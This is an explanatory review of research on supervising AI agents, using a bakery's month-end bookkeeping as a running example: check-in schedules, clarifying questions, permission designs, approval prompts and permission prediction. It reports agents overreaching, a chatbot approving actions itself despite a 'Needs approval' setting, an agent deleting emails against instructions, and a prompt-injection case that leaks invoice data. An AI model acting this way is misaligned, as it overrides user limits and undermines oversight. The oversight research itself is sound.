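Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with checking only at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community, most of whom used language models at least weekly. Each person supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. They did each kind of task once with each method of checking, on different content but with the error in the same place. Each person also did one trial without an error.

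With intermediate checks, the average time fell by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. It fell by 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred checking at the end and 2 had no preference.

Almost all the time saved came from trials with early errors. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error was early and by about 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was late. The comparison used only trials with an error. Extra checks can only add time when the agent makes no errors, so the average saving over ordinary work would be smaller.

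The number of checks may matter more than their exact positions. In simulations of the same three tasks, the researchers also placed checks at random, at many different frequencies. Their own schedule was only slightly faster than random placement at the best frequency.

Participants in the experiment spent most of the measured time waiting, with 78% taken up by the agent's work, 13% by confirming and 9% by diagnosis. A participant in a 15-minute session has to wait, but a bakery owner can serve customers while the agent repeats a step. If her waiting time counts as zero in the five-step example, the fastest schedule has one check, at the end, and takes 4.96 units, compared with 5.17 for checks after steps 2 and 5. Anyone planning check-ins for a busy owner should therefore count her attention separately from the agent's running time, which will usually lead to fewer interruptions.

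### When the last step is a payment

The fastest schedule in the five-step example would be a poor one for the bakery, because the owner checks after step 2 and then not until after step 5, when the agent has already sent the money. There is a 23.5% chance that a mistake in step 3 or 4 made the payment list wrong. The formula treats such a mistake as a delay because it assumes that the agent can redo any step, but the agent can't get back money it has sent to a thief.

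Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest including money and risk in the cost of redoing a step, and studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. If a check is required before step 5, the fastest schedule changes to checks after steps 2, 4 and 5, and the expected time rises only from 7.51 to 7.95 units. If a unit is one minute, letting the owner see the payment list before the money leaves adds about 26 seconds.

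The forced check matters more as the agent improves, because the other checks disappear. The table compares the original success rates with those of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time.

| Schedule | Original success rates | 95% at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Check after every step | 8.96 | 5.79 |
| Check only at the end, even after an error | 9.68 | 2.79 |
| Fastest schedule | 7.51 (after 2 and 5) | 2.79 (after 5) |
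| Fastest with a check before payment | 7.95 (after 2, 4 and 5) | 3.40 (after 4 and 5) |

At a 95% success rate per step, the fastest schedule checks only after the payments have gone out, when there is an 18.5% chance that at least one of the four earlier steps went wrong. The researchers also found that checks became less frequent as the success rate rose in a 16-step image-editing task. Up to 70% per step, the fastest schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained, although about 15% of such tasks would still contain a mistake.

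The owner can decide whether to check before payment by comparing the cost of the check with the expected cost of a mistake. Suppose the check costs her $4 and she would catch any mistake. If each of the four earlier steps has a 95% chance of being right, the check is worthwhile when a wrong payment list would cost her more than about $22. At 99% each, the threshold is about $102. The $1,840 flour invoice is far above both.

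But the formula assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result always recognizes it. That was fair in the experiment, because participants had a description of the expected outcome, but people reviewing an agent's real work often miss errors. If the owner notices only half of them, the check before payment prevents half as much loss, and the break-even figures double to about $43 and $203.

A missed error also misleads the owner in later checks. Suppose she approves the matched bills after step 2 without noticing that one belongs to another delivery. When the payment list later looks wrong, she starts looking from step 3 because she believes everything before it is right. She could inspect steps 3 and 4 and find nothing wrong with either.

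The check before payment should show the owner things she can judge, such as what she ordered and what arrived. The software should then send exactly the list she approved.

Two other assumptions fit bookkeeping less well than image editing. The formula treats everything after a mistake as wrong, but filing the $62 hardware charge in the wrong category doesn't spoil the match between bills and deliveries. Where errors stay separate, the agent has less to redo and the owner needs fewer intermediate checks. The formula also assumes that the true success rate of each step is known. If the software used 95% when the original rates were correct, it would schedule a single check at the end, and the job would take 9.68 units instead of 7.51. An overconfident agent would get too little supervision. Zhou and colleagues recommend taking the rates from records of real use, and starting with low rates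 and raising them as the agent proves reliable.

### When an answer still helps

A check can show that the agent has misunderstood the job, but by then the agent has done some of the work. A clarifying question can prevent the misunderstanding if the agent asks early enough. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how quickly the value of an answer falls as the task goes on.

The researchers took 84 tasks from three benchmarks, each with a piece of information removed from the instructions. They prevented the agents from asking questions and instead supplied the missing information in a message that began with words like "By the way". They sent it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model needed with full instructions. For comparison, the agents also did each task with full instructions and with the information missing throughout. The experiment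 covered four models and more than 6,000 runs.

The missing information could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or background knowledge. The table shows how often a model succeeded at least once in three attempts on two of the benchmarks. The tool tasks took 6 to 20 actions, and the code repairs took up to 121.

| When the information arrived | Goal, tool tasks | Input, tool tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
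|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, information about the goal was almost as useful 10% of the way through as at the start, but had no value by 70%. Information about an input lost its value more gradually. An agent that doesn't know which database table holds the customer records can search the tables and may find the right one, but if it doesn't know the user wants a spreadsheet, it produces the wrong kind of file.

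According to the paper's summary, clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. The table supports this only weakly for the tool tasks and not at all for code repair, where even the latest answers helped. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

The third benchmark, which simulates office work, is closest to the bakery but provides the least evidence about timing. The models failed most of its tasks even with full instructions, so an early answer could hardly help. It does show that late answers waste work. When the information arrived 10% of the way through, none of the agent's earlier actions had been unnecessary, but up to 21.7% had been when it arrived at 90%.

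In a separate set of 300 office sessions, the agents could choose when to ask questions, and their instructions warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Claude but completed fewer, 3% against 11%. Newer models have replaced all three and may time their questions better.

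Before starting the bakery's month-end close, the agent should settle the goal by asking, "Do you want me to pay October's bills, or just list what you owe?" It should also ask then about rules such as keeping $3,000 in the account for wages, because an answer that arrives after it has paid the suppliers is too late. In code repair, models that learned of a missing rule 10% of the way through the task succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 68% when they learned of it at 90% and 56% when they never did. If the mill's delivery notes are missing, the agent can first search the mailbox and the shared folders, and ask only if that fails.

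### When people want to hear from an agent

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write two briefs for a project lasting several months, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice as long as those for the colleague. Participants expected the AI to keep going when it should stop and think, so several wrote rules for when it had to report back.

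Participants scheduled some check-ins by time and tied others to stages of the work. One participant wanted a daily report on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next. A researcher planning a literature review told the AI to get her approval of the search criteria before searching. Participants also wanted check-ins to slow the AI down enough that they could keep up with it, a reason the time calculation leaves out.

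Based on these briefs and the interviews that followed, Petridis and colleagues propose that an AI system check in when it reaches a milestone or meets something ambiguous. Check-ins should be infrequent and easy to answer, because participants wanted control without having to manage the system constantly. While it waits for an answer, the system could prepare both versions of the ambiguous part for the person to compare. At the bakery, the agent could draft one payment list with every supplier paid now and another with the later bills left until their due dates.

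The participants were researchers, engineers and designers with long experience of AI, and they wrote their briefs without running them. An owner without that experience may not know which milestones to name. The researchers suggest that the system first do a small version of the job from beginning to end, which would suit her better, although they haven't tested this. The bakery's agent could take one supplier's bills through matching, the bank comparison and a draft payment, then show her the result. If it has confused the mill's order and invoice numbers, she can correct that after one supplier instead of thirty.

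## Three permission designs tried by people without software backgrounds

An owner can also have the agent check in based on the kind of action rather than the stage of the job. She might want to hear about every payment, whether it belongs to the month-end close or a rush order. She could approve each action herself, have a second AI model review the actions, or set standing rules for the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared how these three designs worked for people with no professional software background. Those who set their own rules allowed the most overreach by the agent.

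### One simulated day

Yan recruited U.S. residents through the testing service UserTesting, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and paid each participant $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The 113 people in the analysis each supervised the same fictional assistant through a scripted day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and wrapping up travel plans.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages. Some of the overreach looked helpful, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but the designs differed in who decided:

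- **Per-action approval (34 people).** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review (44 people).** Before the study, Claude Sonnet 5 had compared each action with the assigned task. It let eight actions run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. It had no option to block an action itself.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

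### More overreach went through

Standing rules blocked 39.6% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for per-action approval and 53.9% for automatic review. After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant. That difference amounts to about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person in a single day under standing rules.

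All three designs let most of the required work go ahead. Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions under per-action approval and 96.9% under automatic review. The rate was also high under standing rules, although "never" rules blocked 11 required actions across the group.

Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 under per-action approval to 10.9, close to the 10.0 under automatic review. Answering prompts took about 98 seconds per person, compared with 142 seconds under per-action approval, but writing the rules took up most of the time saved. Total time was about 7% lower, with an interval from 27% lower to 19% higher. An owner writes her rules only once, so she might still save time over a month, which a one-day study couldn't measure.

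Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs. Their ratings of effort, uncertainty and understanding didn't differ reliably either, so the people who let the agent overreach more apparently didn't notice that their protection was weaker.

### Why "ask" stopped so little

Most participants used their rules to put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four of their rules.

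| Kind of action | Ask | Never | Allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Send or publish information | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete something | 29 | 1 | 5 |
| Access private information | 23 | 10 | 2 |
| All rules | 114 | 16 | 10 |

(In the first three rows, the split between "never" and "allow" follows from the totals that Yan reports.)

Together, these 35 people faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and the people approved 133 of them (67%). In total, 148 overreach actions went through, and a person had explicitly approved 133 of those.

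The next table shows how often each overreach action went through. For standing rules, it gives both the approval rate among people who saw a prompt and the share of all 35 people for whom the action ran.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules, when asked | Standing rules, all 35 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% | 94% |
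| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% | 63% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% | 57% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% | 57% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% | 54% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% | 49% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% | 60% |

People who chose "never" didn't see a prompt, so those who saw one may have been more willing to say yes. That could explain some of the high approval rate, but not the weaker protection overall, because the last column counts everyone and every action still went through more often than under the other two designs.

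The standing rules that decided any actions helped slightly, blocking twice as many overreach actions as they allowed. If people had approved prompted actions only as often as the per-action group did, standing rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, about the same as per-action approval, with seven fewer prompts per person.

According to Yan, setting a useful standing rule requires a person to know what she wants and to commit to it for cases she hasn't seen yet. Choosing "ask" lets her put off that commitment. This was often reasonable. Before the simulated day, participants had said how the assistant should handle two examples in each category. When their two answers differed, participants usually chose "ask" as the rule. But when both answers were "allow" or both were "never", they set the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

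This better explains why so many decisions came back as prompts than why people then approved them. Yan says the study can't identify the reason for the higher approval rate. Fatigue from the number of prompts is an unlikely cause, because this group saw far fewer than the per-action group. The overreach was also no harder to spot among routine requests, since it made up about half of the prompts under standing rules and 39% under per-action approval. People may relax when a prompt comes from a rule they wrote, because the safeguard seems to be working, but the study didn't test this.

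Approving overreach can be reasonable. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and many probably found it useful. But excluding that call slightly widens the gap between standing rules and per-action approval, from 20 to 22 points. Participants also received 56 prompts about actions similar to ones they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but an owner who chooses "ask" shouldn't assume she will later apply the judgment she has now.

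### Matching tools to plain consequences

A rule such as "ask before spending money" works only if the software can identify which tools spend money, and a tool's technical name may not make that clear. Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, to link such rules to the tools they cover. When the agent connects to a service, Claude Sonnet 5 reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labels what the tool does, whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.

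The proxy stores these labels. Each time the agent calls a tool, the proxy looks up the owner's rule and runs the action, blocks it or asks her. If several rules apply, the proxy follows the strictest. If the labels are missing or the model reports low confidence, the proxy asks her.

Three people independently labeled 120 tools. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions, then tested the model on the other 100. It identified the main action correctly for 90% of those tools, but matched the complete set of action labels for only 69%. It matched the human labels for data sensitivity 77.8% of the time and for effects outside the user's own environment 86.9% of the time.

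Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Asking the owner about low-confidence cases reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, it also gave five of them different action labels across runs.

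Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools in the test set, so the mapper may be more accurate on everyday ones. But Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the mapper isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Its errors didn't affect the experiment with participants, because Yan had assigned every action to a category by hand.

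Even a perfect mapper of this kind wouldn't catch the flour invoice, because it classifies the tool and ignores the details of each call. The agent would use the same payment tool to send money to the mill's old account or a thief's new one.

### How far the result carries

Participants couldn't lose money or privacy in the experiment, so a bakery owner may check a payment from her own account more carefully than they would have. But after three months of prompts, she may check less carefully than they did after 11 minutes.

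The three designs also differed in several ways, including when people decided, how many prompts they saw and what they had read beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that the design in which people wrote their own rules gave weaker protection than the other two, but not that writing the rules was the cause.

Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random either. Yan initially assigned people at random, then recruited more for standing rules alone because that group was small. The extra recruitment doesn't explain the result, because the gap was even larger among the first 94 eligible participants, only 16 of whom were in the standing-rules group. In that sample, standing rules differed from per-action approval by 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) and from automatic review by 19.0 points (4.4 to 33.5).

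The automatic review was also weaker than what some products now offer, because it could refer a doubtful action to a person but not block it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer that does block actions. In a test of coding work with 1,053 paid participants, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Participants refused it 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

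Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and its testers worked on a practice project where they had little to lose. The finding still matters to small firms because in late October 2026 the company began making this kind of review the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. However, the reviewer may not detect a false bank account, even if it can detect destructive commands.

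### Rules that settle something

The strongest case for standing rules comes from the private-data category. Both private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any required work. Only ten of the 35 people chose it. If all 35 had chosen it and changed nothing else, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from about 40% to 54%.

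A "never" rule for spending would have been less useful because it would have prevented the ride to the airport as well as the insurance and the lounge pass. A "never" rule for payments would cause the same problem at the bakery, since the agent can't do its job if it is never allowed to prepare or send one. The owner needs narrower rules that she is willing to commit to.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested a way to offer such rules when an agent asks for permission. Many products let a user allow an action once or always allow the whole tool. Their software adds choices in between, such as always allowing emails to a specific recipient with files from a specific folder. If a later action goes beyond those limits, the software asks again.

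In the study, 16 people used both versions. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions when it was limited, and in 13.3% when it covered a whole tool. The narrower rules then handled 41.9% of the agent's tool calls without another prompt. This suggests that people will make decisions in advance when the choice is specific enough. But these participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine used AI agents every day. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. A bakery owner might also pick a narrow rule just to dismiss the prompt, though it would do less damage than a broad one.

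Participants also wrote prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else. The software correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The failures included vague prohibitions. For example, it is unclear whether "don't touch my photos" allows the agent to look at them. A product should show the owner how it has interpreted her rule before relying on it.

The bakery's three cases call for different rules:

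- **The flour invoice.** "Never pay a supplier's new bank account until I have confirmed it by phone." Regular payments to the old account can continue.
- **The hardware charge.** "Put unclear purchases in the holding account and ask me on Friday."
- **The late refund.** "Refund up to $100 if the request is no more than three days late. Ask me about anything else."

The owner wouldn't think of all these on her first day. Yan suggests that software look for patterns in her answers and propose a narrower rule for her to confirm, for example after she repeatedly approves messages to the same person. A product could go further and predict her permissions automatically, but a proposed rule at least gives her something to read and reject. But her earlier approvals are weak evidence on their own. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather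 than a preference, so the software should show her several past cases that the rule would have covered, including one near its limit.

Yan also proposes showing people, before they choose "ask," what interruptions to expect. At the bakery, the settings screen might read: "Last week this rule would have interrupted you 23 times, mostly about regular suppliers." For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the owner can cancel. This would suit a calendar change but not a bank transfer.

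An "Ask" setting also works only if the product does ask. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude's chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft, then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The only stricter setting was "Blocked". The product may have changed since, and a draft does little harm, but an owner should test her settings on something small before trusting them with payments.

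An agent can also fail to follow a written instruction to ask first. One safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, and it deleted messages from her inbox anyway. *DelegationBench (2026)* gave models from five families a written policy and a task, then checked whether they acted or asked as the policy required. In a small control set of cases where the model had to ask, accuracy was lower when the missing item was permission than when it was something else. The gap was 10.8 to 24.8 points, depending on the scoring rule.

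### Rewriting the prompt for the flour invoice

The owner will still have to make some decisions, and what she sees on the screen affects how well she makes them. Yan's prompts described each action neutrally and didn't say when the user hadn't asked for it, as with adding $12 travel insurance. All three groups saw the same wording, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may have contributed to the high approval rates overall.

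Approval prompts in existing products can be harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* analyzed 290 user reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a technical command instead of the command's effect on the user's files.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much improving prompts helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full data.

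Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
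| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, but the interval ranged from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each design, and unsafe requests are far rarer in a real business than in this test. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

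The most effective prompt quoted the user's original limit, named the exact action, explained the combined consequence in one statement, and linked to the evidence. "Approve $1,840 to the flour mill?" does only a little of this. It gives an amount and a familiar name, which are the two details a thief would copy correctly. A better prompt, with invented account and phone details, might read:

In one design, the owner's rule is "Never pay a supplier's new bank account until I have confirmed it by phone." When a flour mill's invoice asks for $1,840 to an account ending in 4471, the agent holds the payment because the last 14 went to an account ending in 2093. It links to a comparison of the invoices and tells the owner that it can't tell whether the new account belongs to the mill, and that the money may not be recoverable if it doesn't. It asks the owner to call the mill at 555-0142, the number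 used before this invoice arrived, and not a number from the new invoice or its email. The owner is to ask whether the mill changed banks and have the mill read out the new account number. The owner can then keep the payment on hold, report that the mill confirmed the account, or report that the mill did not send the invoice. The bill is due Friday, but the agent won't pay it unless the owner confirms the account.

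The heading starts with what has changed, and the next lines let the owner see the difference without understanding how invoice fraud works. The warning that she may not recover the money follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts show whether an action can be undone. The phone instruction matches advice from Britain's National Crime Agency.

The buttons also change what she is confirming. She can honestly tap "Approve" because she is willing to pay, but she can honestly tap "The mill confirmed this account" only after calling. She could still tap it without calling. A stricter version would hide the new account number, ask her to type the last four digits that the mill reads to her, and keep the payment on hold unless they matched the invoice. Neither version has been tested with users.

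Showing this much detail for every bill would be a mistake. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, people took about twice as long to answer the most effective prompt as the short one. At that speed, twenty prompts a day would take the owner 11 minutes, not counting phone calls. The full version should appear only when something important has changed, and narrower standing rules should let most regular payments go through without a prompt.

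## Predicting what an owner would permit

An agent can try to predict an owner's answer about a late refund before asking her, even if she has never written a rule about late refunds. It can infer her preferences from the refunds she has approved or refused and the agent's drafts she has rewritten. It can also draw on how other bakers run their shops, since she may run hers in much the same way. If its predictions are good enough, the agent could stop asking about the cases it can predict.

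### What approvals, corrections and similar people reveal

An owner's past approvals are the easiest evidence to use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that software could learn to stop asking about actions a user always approves, such as web searches. But each approval covers only one proposal. If an owner approves a refund, her approval doesn't show why she agreed, whether she read the request, or whether she would have preferred something the agent didn't offer, such as store credit. The record also covers only the cases in which the agent asked, so it gains no new answers about refunds once the agent pays them without asking.

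Corrections contain more information because the owner supplies the alternative. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a language model compares an agent's plan or email with the user's edited version and summarizes the change. In one example, a user removes two people from an outreach plan but keeps others who are faculty members. The edit could mean that the user wants to contact only faculty, or that the user has already spoken to the other two.

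The text an owner leaves unchanged is weaker evidence than their edits, because they may not fix everything they dislike. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) simulates a "weak user" who behaves this way. Edits can also mislead, and *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to clinical documentation, warns against treating every edit as correct.

Other people's choices are most useful when the owner is new and has no record of her own choices. They show what is usual among people who have answered as she has, but not where she differs from them. For example, a baker across town may forgive late customers because she can afford to, while this owner may not be able to.

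### How the permission predictor works

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicted a person's permission choices from their own past choices and those of similar people. They asked 205 U.S. participants to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as a Social Security number with a tax program. Participants could choose "always share" or "never share", or they could answer yes or no for that one time and be asked again the next.

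Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of the entertainment data but only 22.2% of the financial data. Individuals often chose consistently within one area of life, and many people made similar choices, which makes prediction possible.

The first part of the predictor uses one person's history. A prompt tells o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, to act as a permission assistant. The prompt gives the person's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and views on privacy. It then lists earlier decisions, each with the request, the tool, the type of data and the person's answer. It ends with a new request, and the model predicts the person's answer and states its confidence. The model needs no retraining, so it can handle types of data that the person has never been asked about.

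The second part uses collaborative filtering, a technique common in recommendation systems. It starts with a table that has a row for each person, a column for each kind of request, and a yes or no wherever someone has answered. Most cells are empty, and the program has to predict what belongs in them:

1. It links each person to the requests they have answered.
2. It gives every person and every request a list of numbers, then repeatedly averages each list with the lists linked to it. People who answer alike end up with similar numbers.
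3. It multiplies a person's numbers by a request's numbers, pair by pair, and adds the results. With invented numbers, a person at (0.8, 0.1) and a request at (0.9, 0.3) score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.75.
4. It predicts a yes if the score is above a set cutoff.

The software combines the two parts by adding the second part's most reliable predictions, which cover 35% of requests, to the language model's prompt as extra examples. The language model then makes the final prediction. Including the less reliable predictions made the results worse. The language model also tended to follow the second part's predictions when they were wrong, so an owner with unusual preferences could get an answer that suits other owners but not her.

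### How often the predictor is right

The predictor improved quickly once it had a few of a person's earlier answers.

| Earlier queries in the person's history | Accuracy | Share of unwanted requests it wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers used for scoring were approvals. A program that always predicted yes would have been right 69.3% of the time, but it would also have allowed every request that people refused, so an owner should look at the last column as well as at accuracy. Even with the full history, the predictor wrongly allowed about 350 of the 2,319 requests that people had refused.

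When Wu and colleagues counted only predictions made with high confidence, accuracy rose to 94.4%. But these covered only 25.9% of requests, so people would still have had to decide the rest. About 110 of the 1,960 high-confidence predictions were wrong. The accuracy figure doesn't separate wrong approvals from wrong refusals, which would have very different consequences for an owner.

The scoring also left out every answer that told the assistant to ask again next time. On average, participants gave such answers for about 55% of the data they considered. The study therefore tested the predictor only on questions that people were willing to answer permanently. An agent deciding whether to interrupt its owner also needs to predict when she wants to be asked, and the study didn't test whether the predictor could do this.

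Results were worse for some types of data and some people. For payment details, accuracy was 59.1%, and the predictor refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed. Among the fifth of participants who were hardest to predict, accuracy averaged 69.7%. Accuracy was 49% for one person who shared freely in areas such as travel and health but rarely in finance or shopping. A bakery owner who is generous to customers and strict with suppliers could be hard to predict for the same reason.

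Asking people to describe their preferences helps only a little in predicting what they would permit. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) had 307 smartphone users explain their views on privacy, then decide whether to grant apps various permissions. GPT-4o agreed with 66.5% of their decisions without reading the explanations and 70.4% after reading them. For some people agreement fell, in one case by 33 points. Some of the ten people whose results worsened most had described themselves as strict but approved permissions freely, or the reverse.

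### Counting approvals at the bakery

Suppose the bakery's agent has asked about ten late refunds and the owner has approved nine. The simplest way to predict her next answer starts with a uniform prior, the assumption that before she has answered anything, every approval rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After a approvals in n cases, the estimated probability of another approval is:

(a + 1) / (n + 2)

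If the owner has approved nine of ten past requests, the estimated probability of approval is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83. The agent needs a probability of 0.958 to pay a $95 refund without asking, so it should keep asking. Paying without asking would have an expected cost of $15.83, compared with $4 for a question.

If the owner had never refused, the agent would pass the threshold after 22 approvals, when the estimate reaches 23/24. With one refusal, it would need 45 approvals. She has refused once, so she would have to approve the next 36 late refunds in a row.

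The agent can stop asking sooner if it also uses the choices of similar owners. Suppose it counts what it knows about other bakers as eight approvals and no refusals. It would then need only 14 approvals from the owner herself. But if she is less permissive than they are, it would stop asking too soon.

For the flour invoice, the same formula requires 458 approvals without a refusal, which would take almost nine years at one bill a week. Even that many approvals would not be evidence about a new bank account.

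The formula also assumes that the cases are alike, so that each answer is equally informative about the next. One unusual refund is enough to violate this assumption. Suppose the owner has approved 22 late refunds, all for customers who had never asked for one before, and then a customer who got a refund last week asks for another $95. If the agent counts this as one more late refund, its estimate is 0.958 and it pays. If it treats repeat requests as a separate group, it has no past decisions to go on, so its estimate is 1/2 and paying has an expected cost of $47.50.

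Suppose the agent asks and the owner refuses. If the agent adds this refusal to the common record, its estimate for every late refund falls to 23/25, or 0.92. It then starts asking about ordinary refunds again, even though her view of them hasn't changed, and she must approve 23 more before it stops. Those questions would cost her $92.

Dividing cases into groups avoids this mistake but leaves fewer answers in each group. If the agent separates refunds by amount, delay, product and customer, it may never collect 22 answers in any one group. A practical compromise is to keep the groups broad but ask whenever a case has a feature that no earlier case had. When the owner refuses, the agent should also ask why, because it can learn which difference mattered from an answer like "she was here last week".

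### Careless approvals

The calculation assumes that every yes is a considered decision, but people with standing rules in Yan's experiment approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. If the bakery owner taps yes 22 times without reading the requests, the agent would have grounds to stop asking by this calculation, but it wouldn't know what she would permit if she read them.

Partial attention is harder to detect. Suppose the owner wants to pay 80% of late refunds, but reads only half of the requests and approves the rest automatically. She would approve 90% overall, which would look like a fairly firm preference, and more data would only make the agent more confident in the wrong figure.

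Groschupp and colleagues found signs of this problem when they showed people cases where the model's decision differed from theirs. When people had allowed a request that the model refused, they sided with the model 59.8% of the time after reading its explanation. Some of those approvals were probably mistakes, although the researchers acknowledge that the explanations may simply have been persuasive.

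An agent can require stronger evidence to allow something than to refuse it. When Groschupp and colleagues required the model to be fully confident before allowing a request, but only 50% confident before refusing, it decided 64.3% of cases and never allowed anything the person had refused. But in 30% of the cases it decided, it refused something the person had allowed. A bakery agent could ask the owner whenever it predicts a refusal, so that such an error would cost $4 instead of losing a customer, but it would then decide far fewer cases by itself.

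The agent could also give more weight to answers that took some thought. If the owner chooses between a refund, store credit and a polite refusal, or adds a reason, she has probably read the request. A one-tap approval could count for less, or for nothing, though the agent would then learn more slowly.

### Preferences that change

An owner who forgave late customers in spring may stop doing so when flour prices rise. By then the agent may be confident enough to have stopped asking, so it has no chance to learn of the change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem directly.

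One study compared four versions of an agent. The first had no memory. The second could ask a question before acting and remember the answer. The third couldn't ask but received a correction after a mistake. The fourth could ask and also received corrections. Language models simulated the users, with help from a fixed program in the shopping tasks.

In the household tasks, the agent had to fetch or put away the right object for each of 40 simulated users. It first learned each user's preferences by repeating 30 tasks several times, and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again on the same tasks, and gave it a second test. They ran a similar experiment on online shopping with 20 users.

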